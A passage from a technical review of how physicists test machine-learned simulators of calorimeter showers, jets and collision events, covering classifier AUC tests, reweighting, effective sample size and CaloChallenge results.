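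A stricter closure test is to train a new classifier to separate the reweighted events from the reference. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) notes that this classifier can be larger than the one that produced the weights, and that its AUC should be 0.5 if the weights are perfect. The test can also reveal rounding errors. For example, a score of 0.99999999 rounds to 1 in single precision, which makes the weight infinite.

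*Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (2026) used this test on two simulated samples that differed by a known shift. The classifier separated the samples before reweighting, and its AUC moved to 0.5 afterwards. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times gave a null distribution, which shows how much the AUC would vary by chance. A null distribution made this way is approximate when only one sample has unequal weights, because the events are not fully exchangeable.

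Theory sometimes provides an independent value for the weights. *Neural simulation-based inference of the Higgs trilinear self-coupling via off-shell Higgs production* (2025) compared neural-network reweighting with reweighting by calculated probabilities of the hard scattering. This kind of comparison is not possible for Geant4 showers.

### Reweighting as a repair

The same weights can correct the generator's output. Averaging any quantity over generated events, with each event multiplied by *w*, gives the reference average:

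∫ *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*) *w*(*x*) *h*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) *h*(*x*) d*x*.

*DCTRGAN* (2020) proposed this as a finishing step for generative models, in which a second network assigns a weight to each event and the generator stays unchanged.

Physicists use the same method to match conventional simulation to recorded data. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (2026) does this in two stages. The first classifier takes only the particle's transverse momentum and direction and a measure of the background activity in the event as input, and its weights correct those quantities. The second also takes the shower's features, and its weights correct the shower's shape at a given momentum without including corrections for errors in the momentum distribution.

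Reweighting reduces statistical precision. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is *N*/(1 + the variance of the weights). If 1% of 100,000 generated events have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.91, the effective size is 55,000. Most of the loss is in the corrected region, where 1,000 generated events represent 10,000 reference events. A count there has a relative uncertainty of 3.2% instead of 1%.

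*Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) warns that good closure may depend on a few events with very large weights. It recommends checking how many events make up half the total weight. Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves part of the fault uncorrected.

Resampling turns weighted events into ordinary ones. The simplest method keeps each event with probability *w*/*w*<sub>max</sub>, where *w*<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight. In the example, it keeps 10,000 of the 100,000 events. Adding one event with a weight of 100 would reduce this to about 1,000, but would lower the effective size of the weighted sample only from 55,000 to 52,000. *Efficient many-jet event generation with Flow Matching* (2025) therefore sets a lower maximum, so that events above it contribute at most, say, 1% of the total.

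Keeping the weights is usually more efficient than resampling. *Event generation with exponential scaling in multiplicity using AmpliCol* (2026) uses weights to correct events from an approximate calculation to a more complete one. Resampling kept 60–80% of the events, while keeping the weights reduced the effective sample size by less than 2.5%. Resampling makes sense if each event must still go through a slow step such as detector simulation. It also suits very fast generators, since one that is 100 times faster than Geant4 is still about ten times faster after discarding nine showers in ten.

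### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Allaire, Maiboroda and Rousseau (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Digital Twin Engine InterTwin for calorimeter simulation*, wanted to bring the errors of CaloINN, a shower generator based on normalizing flows, below 10% in the tails, at the level of the most extreme 0.1% of showers. They planned to train CaloINN on a sample with extra extreme showers, then correct the frequency of these showers with classifier weights. They expected this to less than double the computing time.

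In September 2026 the group presented results from a related method, described in *Improving neural generative models with density estimation and Monte-Carlo resampling* (Allaire, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026). They combined classifier weights with the simple resampling method and with Markov chain Monte Carlo. A common version of Markov chain Monte Carlo compares each new shower with the current one. It accepts the new shower if its weight is larger, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the current one's. If it rejects the new shower, it repeats the current one, so the sample contains duplicates, but it needs no maximum weight. Both methods brought a range of high-level features closer to the reference.

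They obtained similar improvements by resampling the random noise that the flow turns into showers, which takes much less computation. The idea comes from *Latent Space Refinement for Deep Generative Models* (Winterhalder, Bellagente and Nachman, 2021). A smooth transformation cannot split one connected region of noise into separate regions, so a flow tends to produce false events between them. Removing the noise that leads to these events gets rid of them. *ELSA* (2023) describes several ways to do this, including training another network to produce the corrected noise.

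In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) used classifier weights to train a second generator. Their data were simulated collisions that produce a pair of top quarks, described by 16 variables. They trained the first generator, a flow, for only 100 steps, and it produced too many events at very low and very high pair masses. Classifier weights removed almost all of this error. They then trained a second flow to match the first flow's density multiplied by the weights. The second flow produces unweighted events, but it inherited percent-level errors from its target. Because the first flow was deliberately poor, the result does not show how much a well-trained generator would gain. The method also requires a first generator with a known density, which rules out GANs.

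The most detailed measurements of what reweighting can achieve come from conventional simulations of neutrinos hitting carbon nuclei. In *A Transformer-based Method for Neutrino Event Generator Reweighting*, Cudd, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to reweight events from one simulation to match another, capping the weights at 50. They used a test to define the effective sample size as the number of true target events that would be as useful as the reweighted sample. Unlike the usual formula, this definition also gives a smaller effective sample size when the weights are wrong.

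A million events reweighted from one version of the GENIE simulation to another lost little of their effective size in single-variable tests. These tests excluded events with three or more protons, neutral pions or charged pions. In a stricter test that used five variables together, five trainings of the same network gave noticeably different results. A network with four times as many parameters did worse on average. The loss on test events did not predict which network would give the best weights, so choosing a network by its loss alone is unreliable.

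### Regions the generator never visits

Reweighting changes how much each event counts but does not move events or create new ones. *Learning Minimal-Deviation Corrections for Multi-Dimensional Mismodelling in HEP Simulations* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with methods that learn to generate the target distribution. If *p*<sub>gen</sub> is zero in a region, *p*<sub>gen</sub> × *w* is also zero there for any finite weight *w*. In the earlier example, every generated event has a weight of 0.999, so reweighting leaves all normalised histograms unchanged. The effective sample size is still 100%, although the generated sample is missing 0.1% of the reference distribution.

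*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) rescales its learned ratios to average exactly 1 over the sample being weighted. This is correct when that sample covers the whole target. If it misses a region, the true average is below 1, and the rescaling removes this small sign of the gap.

A flow gives every region some probability, but the probability may be too small to help. If the generator produces one event where the reference has 50, that event receives a weight of 50, and the estimated count has an uncertainty of about 100%. Resampling would only produce copies of the same event.

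Cudd and colleagues saw the effect of missing regions when they reversed the direction of reweighting. One version of GENIE produces kinds of events that the other lacks. The broader version is the better starting point because reweighting can remove its extra events by giving them weights near zero. GENIE and another simulation, NuWro, each lack events that the other produces, so reweighting cannot make either one fully reproduce the other. NuWro events reweighted to match GENIE agreed with a sample of 10,000 GENIE events in reconstructed neutrino energy, but not with a sample of 100,000.

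They suggest mixing events from several simulations that together cover the whole target, then reweighting the mixture. Weights can reduce an excess of events but cannot supply missing ones. Allaire and colleagues' plan to train CaloINN on extra extreme showers follows the same principle. If a shower generator fails at known incident energies, another option is to keep using Geant4 at those energies.

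## Tests of generated calorimeter showers

The classifier test became a standard check for shower generators between 2021 and 2024. Until then, physicists mostly used an indirect version. CaloGAN, the first neural network to show that such generators could work, produced showers in a simplified version of the ATLAS electromagnetic calorimeter with three layers and 504 voxels. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (Paganini, 2019) used classification as a proxy for CaloGAN's performance. In a typical indirect test, an analyst trains one classifier to tell positrons from pions in Geant4 showers, trains another on generated showers, and compares their performance. A generator can pass even if it gets every shower slightly wrong, as long as the particle types remain equally easy to tell apart.

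### The first direct tests

In *CaloFlow*, Krause and Shih (2021) instead trained classifiers to separate generated showers from Geant4 showers of the same particle. They explain that others had avoided this test because classifiers always identified GAN showers with nearly 100% accuracy. For DCTRGAN, classifier training had to stop after a single epoch because a perfect classifier would have given useless weights.

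CaloFlow uses one normalizing flow to generate the energy in each layer and another to distribute it over the voxels. Krause and Shih tested it with a dense classifier and a convolutional one. The inputs were the voxel energies, the voxel energies scaled to sum to 1 in each layer, or high-level features. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

| Particle | Dense, voxels | Dense, scaled voxels | Dense, high-level | Convolutional, voxels | Convolutional, scaled voxels |
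|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positrons | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.510 | 0.806 |
| Photons | 0.756 | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.511 | 0.724 |
| Charged pions | 0.649 | 0.755 | 0.888 | 0.519 | 0.867 |

For CaloGAN, the AUC was 1.000 in every test with the dense network and at least 0.982 with the convolutional one. CaloGAN left some voxels empty in every shower and placed the average shower off-centre, which made its showers easy for the classifiers to identify. Applying the same 10 keV threshold to the CaloGAN and Geant4 showers did not change the results, so a difference in energy thresholds was not the reason for the high AUCs.

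The dense network reached an AUC of 0.859 on CaloFlow's positron showers, whereas the convolutional network reached only about 0.51 on the same kind of showers, which alone would suggest that CaloFlow was almost perfect. Krause and Shih suggest that the convolutional network did poorly because the showers are mostly empty and always start at the centre, so looking for the same pattern everywhere helps little. Scaling the voxels, which gives more weight to layers with little energy, raised every AUC. This suggests that CaloFlow's errors were mainly in the faint voxels. For pions, the high-level features gave a much higher AUC than the voxels. Krause and Shih attribute this to the voxel classifier, which had to learn from showers that vary far more than those of photons or positrons.

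They also estimated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the cross-entropy, scaled so that 1 means no overlap. With the dense network and unscaled voxels, the divergence was 0.365 for positrons, 0.174 for photons and 0.060 for pions. The AUCs ranked the particles in the same order. For CaloGAN, the divergence was at least 0.993.

Krause and Shih write that CaloFlow was the first generative model to pass this test, meaning that the classifier's accuracy was well below 100%. CaloFlow clearly fails it as a statistical test, because an AUC of 0.756 would be six standard deviations above chance even with only 100 test showers from each source.

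CaloFlow took 36 milliseconds per shower on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 0.07 for CaloGAN and 1,772 for Geant4. In *CaloFlow II*, Krause and Shih (2021) removed most of the speed gap with CaloGAN by distillation, training a second, faster flow to copy the first. The second flow was 500 times faster, and they report that it was just as accurate by the classifier test. Das and colleagues' flow, which reached 0.543 for photons, came later and used a similar three-layer calorimeter.

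### Finer calorimeters

A single flow for all voxels needs too much memory in a finer calorimeter, because the flow's size grows roughly as the square of the number of voxels. *Inductive Simulation of Calorimeter Showers with Normalizing Flows* therefore uses a model, iCaloFlow, that generates one layer at a time, with the previous layer as input. Its developers trained iCaloFlow on the CaloChallenge's two electron datasets and ran each classifier test ten times.

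| Voxels | Version | AUC, voxels | Divergence, voxels | AUC, high-level | Divergence, high-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,480 | Original | 0.797 | 0.210 | 0.798 | 0.214 |
| 6,480 | Distilled | 0.840 | 0.286 | 0.838 | 0.283 |
| 40,500 | Original | 0.911 | 0.465 | 0.941 | 0.561 |
| 40,500 | Distilled | 0.910 | 0.462 | 0.951 | 0.601 |

For the coarser dataset, distillation raised the AUC by 0.04 but cut the time per shower from 121 to 1.3 milliseconds. For the finer dataset, AUCs were higher with high-level features than with voxels, so the voxel classifier again missed real differences.

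For comparison, the paper quotes an AUC of 0.98 on both datasets for CaloScore, a diffusion model. In the CaloChallenge a year later, CaloScore had one of the best results on the coarser dataset, with a voxel AUC of 0.595. The challenge used a different classifier and probably a newer version of CaloScore, so the difference between the two AUCs does not measure how much the generator improved. Between the paper and the challenge, the original iCaloFlow's voxel AUC on the coarser dataset fell from 0.797 to 0.763, and its high-level AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.837.

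### The CaloChallenge

The CaloChallenge removed much of this ambiguity by testing every generator in the same way. Krause and colleagues compared 31 models, 23 of them completely distinct. Most models covered more than one dataset, so there were 59 submissions in total: 15 for the photon dataset, 12 for charged pions, 17 for the electron dataset with 6,480 voxels and 15 for the electron dataset with 40,500 voxels.

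The high-level features were the energy in each layer, the total energy, the centre and width of the shower in each layer, and the fraction of empty voxels. The convolutional network for the electron datasets was an 18-layer ResNet that treated each shower as a three-dimensional image. In the ATLAS datasets, the organisers set every voxel below 1 MeV to zero. The electronic noise in an ATLAS cell is at least about 10 MeV, so differences below 1 MeV have no effect on physics.

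The table gives the AUC for Geant4 against Geant4, the lowest AUC of any submission, and the median.

| Dataset | Classifier | Geant4 | Best submission | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons, 368 voxels | Dense, voxels | 0.499 | 0.626 (CaloINN) | 0.845 |
| | Dense, high-level | 0.499 | 0.536 (CaloDiffusion) | 0.726 |
| Pions, 533 voxels | Dense, voxels | 0.609 | 0.676 (DNNCaloSim) | 0.869 |
| | Dense, high-level | 0.558 | 0.652 (CaloDiffusion) | 0.874 |
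| Electrons, 6,480 voxels | Dense, voxels | 0.500 | 0.531 (CaloDREAM) | 0.763 |
| | Dense, high-level | 0.499 | 0.521 (CaloDREAM) | 0.891 |
| | ResNet, voxels | 0.500 | 0.680 (CaloDiffusion) | 0.986 |
| Electrons, 40,500 voxels | Dense, voxels | 0.498 | 0.561 (CaloDiffusion) | 0.865 |
| | Dense, high-level | 0.500 | 0.524 (CaloDREAM) | 0.962 |
| | ResNet, voxels | 0.499 | 0.656 (CaloDiffusion) | 1.000 |

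Every submission is statistically distinguishable from Geant4. The lowest AUC in the challenge is 0.521, which is seven standard deviations above chance with 20,000 test showers from each source. A generator would need an AUC below about 0.505 to pass at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The AUCs of the pion submissions also exceed the raised Geant4 values for that dataset.

Diffusion and flow-matching models generally did best, followed by normalizing flows, with GANs and variational autoencoders last. For photons, every GAN and autoencoder had a voxel AUC of at least 0.889. The main exception to the ranking was DNNCaloSim, an autoencoder that had the lowest voxel AUC for pions.

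### How the ranking depends on the test

On the finest dataset, CaloDREAM, a flow-matching model, ranks first, second or third depending on the classifier.

| Generator | Dense, voxels | Dense, high-level | ResNet, voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaloDiffusion | 0.561 | 0.607 | 0.656 |
| Convolutional L2LFlows | 0.588 | 0.733 | 0.919 |
| CaloDREAM | 0.630 | 0.524 | 0.802 |

The more sensitive ResNet could not rank ten of the 15 submissions because it gave them all an AUC of 1.000. One of these, CaloPointFlow, had an AUC of 0.720 with the dense network. Krause and colleagues therefore used the dense networks for their overall comparisons. In the CaloFlow tests, however, the convolutional network was the weaker one, so an analyst cannot judge how sensitive a test will be from the type of network alone.

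For pions, diffusion models and flows had higher AUCs on voxels than on high-level features, while autoencoders and GANs had higher AUCs on high-level features. Krause and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models and flows get the overall shape of a shower right and make most of their errors in faint voxels, while the GANs and autoencoders get the overall shape wrong.

A generator with a good AUC can still be inaccurate in a quantity that matters to physicists. CaloDiffusion had the lowest high-level AUC for photons, but it reproduced the total deposited energy poorly.

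Metrics that use no classifier sometimes disagree sharply with classifier tests. For pions, DNNCaloSim ranked first of twelve by voxel AUC, fifth by high-level AUC and tenth by the Fréchet physics distance (FPD). Its FPD was 0.465, compared with 0.0028 for CaloDiffusion and 0.0005 for Geant4. For photons, the kernel physics distance (KPD) showed no significant defect in CaloDiffusion, CaloScore or the distilled CaloScore, although their high-level AUCs were 0.536, 0.552 and 0.641. The KPD uses the same kind of features as the high-level classifiers, so it missed these defects because it was less sensitive.

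Nearest-neighbour measures can show what kind of failure causes a high AUC. Recall is the fraction of Geant4 showers that lie close to a generated one, relative to the typical spacing of the generated showers. For photons, recall was 0.70 for a second Geant4 sample but 0.003 for Calo-VQ, an autoencoder with an AUC of 0.998. Calo-VQ's showers were too similar to one another and were concentrated in the regions where Geant4 showers are most common.

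### The multiclass results

Krause and colleagues also trained a single classifier to distinguish all the submissions for a dataset, then used it to find which submission the Geant4 showers most resembled. A submission's score is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that submission, averaged over the Geant4 showers. If the classifier gave equal probabilities to 15 submissions, each would score −2.71.

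| Dataset | Classifier | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photons | Dense | CaloDiffusion, −2.19 | CaloINN, −2.20 |
| Pions | Dense | DNNCaloSim, −1.93 | CaloDiffusion, −2.32 |
| Electrons, 6,480 voxels | Dense | CaloDREAM, −2.41 | CaloDiffusion, −2.52 |
| | ResNet | CaloDREAM, −1.98 | CaloDiffusion, −1.99 |
| Electrons, 40,500 voxels | Dense | CaloDREAM, −2.23 | CaloDiffusion, −2.39 |
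| | ResNet | CaloDiffusion, −1.13 | CaloDREAM, −1.42 |

The lowest score was −30.3, for CaloMan on photons. The scores mostly agree with the AUCs, but on the finest-grained dataset CaloDREAM ranks first with the dense multiclass network and third with the dense two-class network on the same voxels.

Krause and colleagues checked whether the classifier could recognise held-out showers from each submission. It could, with one exception. On the coarser electron dataset, the dense network misclassified one of the CaloScore submissions as CaloDREAM, which may have biased the Geant4 result in CaloDREAM's favour. Krause and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on the ordinary two-class test, which does not require showers from all the competing models.

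### Accuracy against speed

The generators with the lowest AUCs were also among the slowest. The table shows selected results for the coarser electron dataset. GPU times are for batches of 100 showers, and CPU times are for one shower at a time.

| Generator | Type | AUC, dense, voxels | AUC, ResNet | GPU, milliseconds | CPU, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaloDREAM | Flow matching | 0.531 | 0.681 | 74 | 17 |
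| CaloDiffusion | Diffusion | 0.577 | 0.680 | 100 | 37 |
| CaloScore | Diffusion | 0.595 | 0.795 | 241 | 134 |
| CaloScore, single-shot | Distilled diffusion | 0.747 | 0.973 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional L2LFlows | Normalizing flow | 0.708 | 0.941 | 14 | 2.0 |
| CaloINN | Normalizing flow | 0.743 | 0.994 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| MDMA | GAN | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| Calo-VQ | Autoencoder | 0.986 | 0.999 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

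The CPU column matters because current simulation software usually generates showers one at a time. When run this way, CaloScore is no faster than Geant4, which takes roughly 100 seconds on average. On the finest dataset, CaloDiffusion takes 205 seconds, about twice as long as Geant4.

Krause and colleagues judged CaloINN the best compromise for photons and for the coarser electron dataset. However, it had 271 million parameters on that electron dataset and was too large for the finest dataset. On the finest dataset, the convolutional L2LFlows was 50 times faster than CaloDiffusion on a GPU. Its AUC was only 0.03 higher than CaloDiffusion's with the dense network but 0.26 higher with the ResNet, so the estimated loss of sample quality from using the faster model depends on the classifier.

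### Generators of 2025 and 2026

The coarser electron dataset is still a common benchmark. *CaloArt* (2026) lists recent results for it alongside those from the CaloChallenge. CaloDiT had AUCs of 0.984 on voxels and 0.912 on high-level features in the challenge.

| Generator | Dense, voxels | Dense, high-level | ResNet, voxels | FPD × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 10.7 |
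| CaloDREAM | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.681 | 25.0 |
| CaloDREAM++ | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 16.0 |
| CaloDiT-2 | 0.594 | 0.560 | – | 20.1 |
| CaloDiT-2, distilled | 0.695 | 0.598 | – | 68.8 |

CaloDREAM++ generates a shower in 34 milliseconds, less than half the time CaloDREAM takes, and has the lowest AUCs with the dense network, 0.512 and 0.516. If the test again used 20,000 showers from each source, these AUCs are still four to six standard deviations above chance. The ResNet's AUC did not improve. CaloDREAM++ therefore seems to have fixed defects that the dense network could detect, but not those that only the ResNet detected.

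Small differences in AUC between papers may come from the classifier. *A Generalisable Generative Model for Multi-Detector Calorimeter Simulation* (2025), which introduced CaloDiT-2, used the default settings of the CaloChallenge's public code. *Lantern* (2026) also ran that code unmodified and describes a network with 512 units in each hidden layer, while the published challenge results come from a network with 2,048. *Lantern* compares its own AUCs with the published ones, so part of any apparent improvement could come from a weaker classifier. Retesting one of the original submissions with the smaller network would show the size of this effect.

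The broad ranking of methods has held up. *Fast, accurate, and precise detector simulation with vision transformers* (2025) compared flow matching with a normalizing flow on the CaloChallenge datasets. Flow matching had the lower AUC throughout, and the normalizing flow performed worse as the voxels became finer. Histogram comparisons are also still used. *CaloTrilogy* (2026), for example, measures differences in individual quantities between showers generated in one or six steps and those from CaloDiffusion, which takes 200 steps.

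Other groups have extended the test to hadronic showers, which come from particles such as pions and vary more from one shower to the next. *CaloHadronic* (2025) used 150,000 Geant4 showers and 500,000 generated ones, and averaged the AUC over five trainings. *Just CaloCHILL* (2026) used 10,000 showers from each source at each energy and eight high-level features, and reported separate AUCs at 20, 50 and 80 GeV. That leaves only 2,000 test showers per source at each energy, so the AUC from a single test has a standard deviation of 0.009, and the test can easily fail to distinguish an AUC of 0.51 from 0.5. *Just CaloCHILL* also left out the number of energy deposits, because several of the competing generators probably produce it with very similar models, so its AUCs do not test whether the generators get that number right.

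*Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* tested a statistical model instead of a neural network. The model uses a copula, which combines the separate distributions of many variables into a joint distribution. The classifier's AUC was 0.597 ± 0.016 for the energy fractions of individual hits and 0.624 ± 0.012 for summary features. The paper describes these results as similar to those of the five best CaloChallenge submissions for electrons, but the comparison is only rough because the calorimeter and classifier were different.

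AI agents can also build competitive generators. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave eight language models the CaloChallenge's photon task and scored the showers with a reward, where higher is better. Published generators scored between 0.64 and 0.72 by the same measure. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.739 with mixtures of Gaussians fitted separately at each energy, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.658 with a small diffusion model. Both then adjusted the generated values to match the training histograms. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.603. The other five scored below 0.32 because they used Gaussian copulas, which did not capture the correlations among the 368 voxels. The evaluation classifier therefore easily identified their showers as generated.

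### Which results include a null distribution

The tables in the CaloFlow and iCaloFlow papers give the AUC and its spread over ten trainings, but do not compare Geant4 against Geant4. *CaloHadronic* likewise gives the spread over five trainings. The three trainings in *Just CaloCHILL* each use a different split between training and test showers, so the spread includes some sampling variation, but three trainings are far too few for a null distribution.

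The CaloChallenge compared two Geant4 samples once per dataset. This exposed the mismatch between the two pion files, but a single comparison does not give a null distribution. For histograms of individual quantities, the organisers compared ten pairs of Geant4 samples, generating nine extra samples of 100,000 showers for the electron datasets, and plotted the range of the results. Running the classifiers on the same pairs would have given a rough null distribution for the AUC. Its absence hardly matters for the challenge itself, because the AUCs are far above 0.5 and the standard formula applies to held-out showers. It matters more for generators like CaloDREAM++, whose AUCs are approaching the statistical limit.

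### Acceptance by the experiments

ATLAS put FastCaloGAN into production, although this generator would probably fail a classifier test badly. Its developers used the distribution of total energy as their figure of merit. Krause and colleagues tested two closely related generators, BoloGAN and CaloShowerGAN, whose developers chose the final training state in a similar way. For pions, the voxel AUCs were 0.913 for BoloGAN and 0.889 for CaloShowerGAN.

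Such a generator can still be useful. ATLAS has a fairly coarse calorimeter and runs about 100 models, one for each slice of the detector, so Krause and colleagues expect it to value small models and tolerate some errors in shower shape. They expect the opposite of CMS, whose new high-granularity calorimeter covers a smaller region in much finer detail. They advise each experiment to evaluate several generators in its own software, because the CaloChallenge tested only isolated showers. In production, the software must also map the voxels onto real detector cells and reconstruct particles from them. LHCb has built a framework that can run any of the CaloChallenge models and check both the showers and the reconstructed quantities.

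## Tests of generated jets and collision events, and of simulation against recorded data

The CaloChallenge ran the same classifiers on every shower generator, but studies of jets and whole collision events usually use different data, features and classifiers, so their AUCs cannot be ranked against one another. Interpreting each result requires knowing what the classifier received as input and how many events it scored.

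### Whole events in a mock search

An analysis at the LHC often reduces each event to ten or twenty quantities. Gavranovič and Kerševan (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables*, trained generators on these quantities, skipping every earlier stage of the simulation. They used HIGGS, a public dataset of simulated collisions with a simplified detector model. Its signal is a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson, and its background is pairs of top quarks that decay to the same particles. They described each event by 18 numbers, including the momenta of the jets and seven invariant masses.

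Their best generator, MADEMOG, is an autoregressive model that draws each quantity from a mixture of Gaussians. A classifier trained to separate its events from the simulated ones reached an accuracy and an AUC just above 0.5. The classifier weights showed that the remaining errors lay mostly in the tails, where the generator had seen few training events. Gavranovič and Kerševan write that two samples are equivalent if a classifier cannot separate them, which is too strong because the classifier may lack power. They split the simulated events in two to get a baseline for four one-dimensional distances, but give no such baseline for the AUC.

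They then used the generated background in a mock search. A second classifier, trained to separate signal from background, selected the most signal-like events. The distributions of its scores for generated and simulated background differed by up to 10%. In mock data where the signal was 5% of the background, a fit recovered the true amount of signal within its uncertainty, but with a small bias that did not shrink with more data. In mock data without a signal, the generated background produced a false signal of well under one standard deviation.

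The bias persists because more data reduce random fluctuations but not errors in the predicted background. If the signal is 5% of the background, a prediction that is 1% too low in the signal region creates a false excess about one fifth the size of the signal. The fit also allowed the background in each bin to vary by 10%, about as much as the largest disagreement in the scores. If the fit had allowed less variation, the same generator might have produced a more significant false signal.

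### Heavy-ion collisions

A collision between two heavy nuclei can produce thousands of particles. Sadek and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simulated collisions of oxygen nuclei, then fine-tuned it on collisions of lead nuclei. The model first generates 11 quantities that describe the whole event, then generates particles to match them. Two of these quantities are the components of the flow vector, which gives the strength and direction of the elliptical pattern in which the particles fly out.

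For oxygen, the AUCs of about 0.5 mentioned earlier came from a dense classifier on the 11 event quantities and a Deep Sets classifier on the list of particles. The number of events in these tests is not stated. If they used all 100,000 validation events and as many generated ones, the classifiers were tested on 15,000 from each source. The AUC for a perfect generator would then have a standard deviation of 0.0033, so a true AUC of 0.51, about three standard deviations above 0.5, would indicate a clear defect.

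The two classifiers also cannot detect a mismatch between an event and its particles, because one takes only the event quantities as input and the other only the particles. Such a mismatch appeared in the lead collisions. The fine-tuned model reproduced the histograms of individual event and particle quantities well. But when Sadek and colleagues recomputed the flow vector from the generated particles, its two components had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.06 with the generated values, compared with 0.99 for oxygen.

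They corrected much of this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises particles whose elliptical pattern points the wrong way. After four epochs, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.82. They report no classifier test for lead. A classifier trained on the particles alone might have detected a missing elliptical pattern, but not one that pointed in a random direction. Detecting a random direction requires a classifier that receives the particles and the event quantities together.

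### Beam backgrounds after detector simulation

When bunches of electrons and positrons cross in a collider, their electromagnetic fields produce extra electron–positron pairs, which create background hits in the innermost detector layers. GuineaPig++, the standard simulation of this process, takes about 15,000 seconds per bunch crossing on one processor core. The diffusion model of Chahine and colleagues takes about 2,500 seconds on the same core and 1.2 seconds on a GPU. They developed it for the FCC-ee, a proposed collider at CERN, using 60,000 simulated crossings that typically contain 500 particles each.

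Before the classifier test, Chahine and colleagues passed the particles from both sources through a Geant4 model of the detector. The classifier received the position, time and energy of each hit in the three innermost layers. In principle, the detector cannot make the samples easier to separate, although Chahine and colleagues expect it to amplify small errors in the generated particles. Both samples go through the same random process, which adds no information about where an event came from, so an ideal classifier would do at least as well on the original particles.

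Testing the hits is useful because it leaves out errors that do not affect the detector. Most of the particles spiral close to the beam, and Chahine and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in about a thousand can reach the innermost layer directly. Among those that can, the generator produced 10–15% too few at the highest energies and momenta. But at the estimated rate, a typical crossing sends less than one particle directly into the layer, so each example may give the classifier little information.

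The AUC of 0.553 was not far above the 0.522 ± 0.024 of the control described earlier, and Chahine and colleagues conclude that the generator is statistically consistent with GuineaPig++ at the level of detector hits. However, if 0.024 is the standard deviation under the null hypothesis, the test would have 80% power only for a true AUC of about 0.56 or more, so the result rules out a large defect but leaves a moderate one possible.

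### Jets tested together with their inputs

Cappelli and colleagues tested FlowSim, a recent jet generator, with NPLM. Kakati and colleagues tested two newer models, nanoHEP and HEP4M, with a held-out AUC. Both models represent a jet as tokens and can translate between seven kinds of object, including the true particles, the tracks they leave, the energies in calorimeter cells, and clusters of those cells. Turning true particles into tracks and clusters is detector simulation, and the reverse is reconstruction. nanoHEP generates tokens one after another, while HEP4M generates all the objects at once.

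The classifier received the input to each task as well as the output, as in an earlier test by FlowSim's developers. Otherwise, a model could pass by returning a realistic detector response that belonged to a different jet. The classifier was a small transformer that also received summary features of the inputs and outputs. Kakati and colleagues used 100,000 events, scored 30% of them and averaged the AUC over five trainings. With identical samples on both sides, the AUC was between 0.500 and 0.502.

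| Task | nanoHEP | HEP4M |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate tracks from true particles | 0.541 | 0.972 |
| Simulate clusters from true particles | 0.517 | 0.984 |
| Reconstruct particles from tracks and clusters | 0.691 | 0.940 |

For clusters, nanoHEP's AUC is close to 0.5 but about seven standard deviations above it, assuming 30,000 scoring events per sample. For tracks, most of the separation may come from converting them to tokens. When Kakati and colleagues converted the reference tracks to tokens and back, a classifier separated the result from the originals with an AUC of 0.54.

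Histograms can be misleading, as they were for HEP4M. Given the input, this model draws each object independently of the others. Over all 1,302 combinations of inputs and outputs, its histograms were fairly close to the reference, with a median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.05, but the median AUC was 0.95 because the objects were not correlated as they are in real jets. For nanoHEP, the median distance was 0.02 and the median AUC was 0.54.

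The AUCs for reconstruction can be above 0.5 even if the reconstruction is as accurate as possible. Many sets of true particles could have produced the same tracks and clusters, but the models always chose the most probable token, and a classifier can detect the missing variation. The specialised reconstruction program HGPflow had an AUC of 0.902 on the same test.

Neither kind of result extends to calorimeter cells. A version of nanoHEP trained on all the tasks generated cells that the classifier could distinguish almost perfectly from reference cells, with an AUC of 0.998. The reference cells had also been tokenized, so the difference came from the generator rather than from tokenization.

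The survey of all 1,302 tasks used a classifier that needed less compute, with 512 events per task, or 128 for tasks that produced cells or similar images. nanoHEP's AUC was within 0.05 of chance for 779 tasks. If this test also scored 30% of its events, the AUC of a perfect generator would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 512 events and 0.07 with 128. The test could therefore have missed a substantial defect in many of the 779 tasks. Kakati and colleagues warn that the scores are useful only for comparison with one another.

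### A generator fitted to recorded data

In all these studies the reference was a simulation. Rolph, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies*, instead used showers they had recorded in 2025 with a prototype crystal calorimeter in a particle beam at CERN. After selecting electrons with energies from 0.2 to 6 GeV, they had about 2.85 million showers, to which they fitted their generators. The test therefore compared generated showers with recorded ones and did not involve Geant4.

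The first test covered only three numbers per shower: its width, the depth at which it deposits the most energy, and a parameter for the shape of its profile along the beam. One generator drew the logarithms of these numbers from a correlated Gaussian distribution, the method used by an existing fast simulation in Geant4. The other used a copula built from the measured distribution of each number.

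At each beam energy, Rolph and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 60% of the showers, used 20% to choose the classifier's final state and scored the remaining 20%. They repeated this for ten random divisions. As a baseline, they split the recorded showers into two random halves and trained the same kind of classifier to tell them apart.

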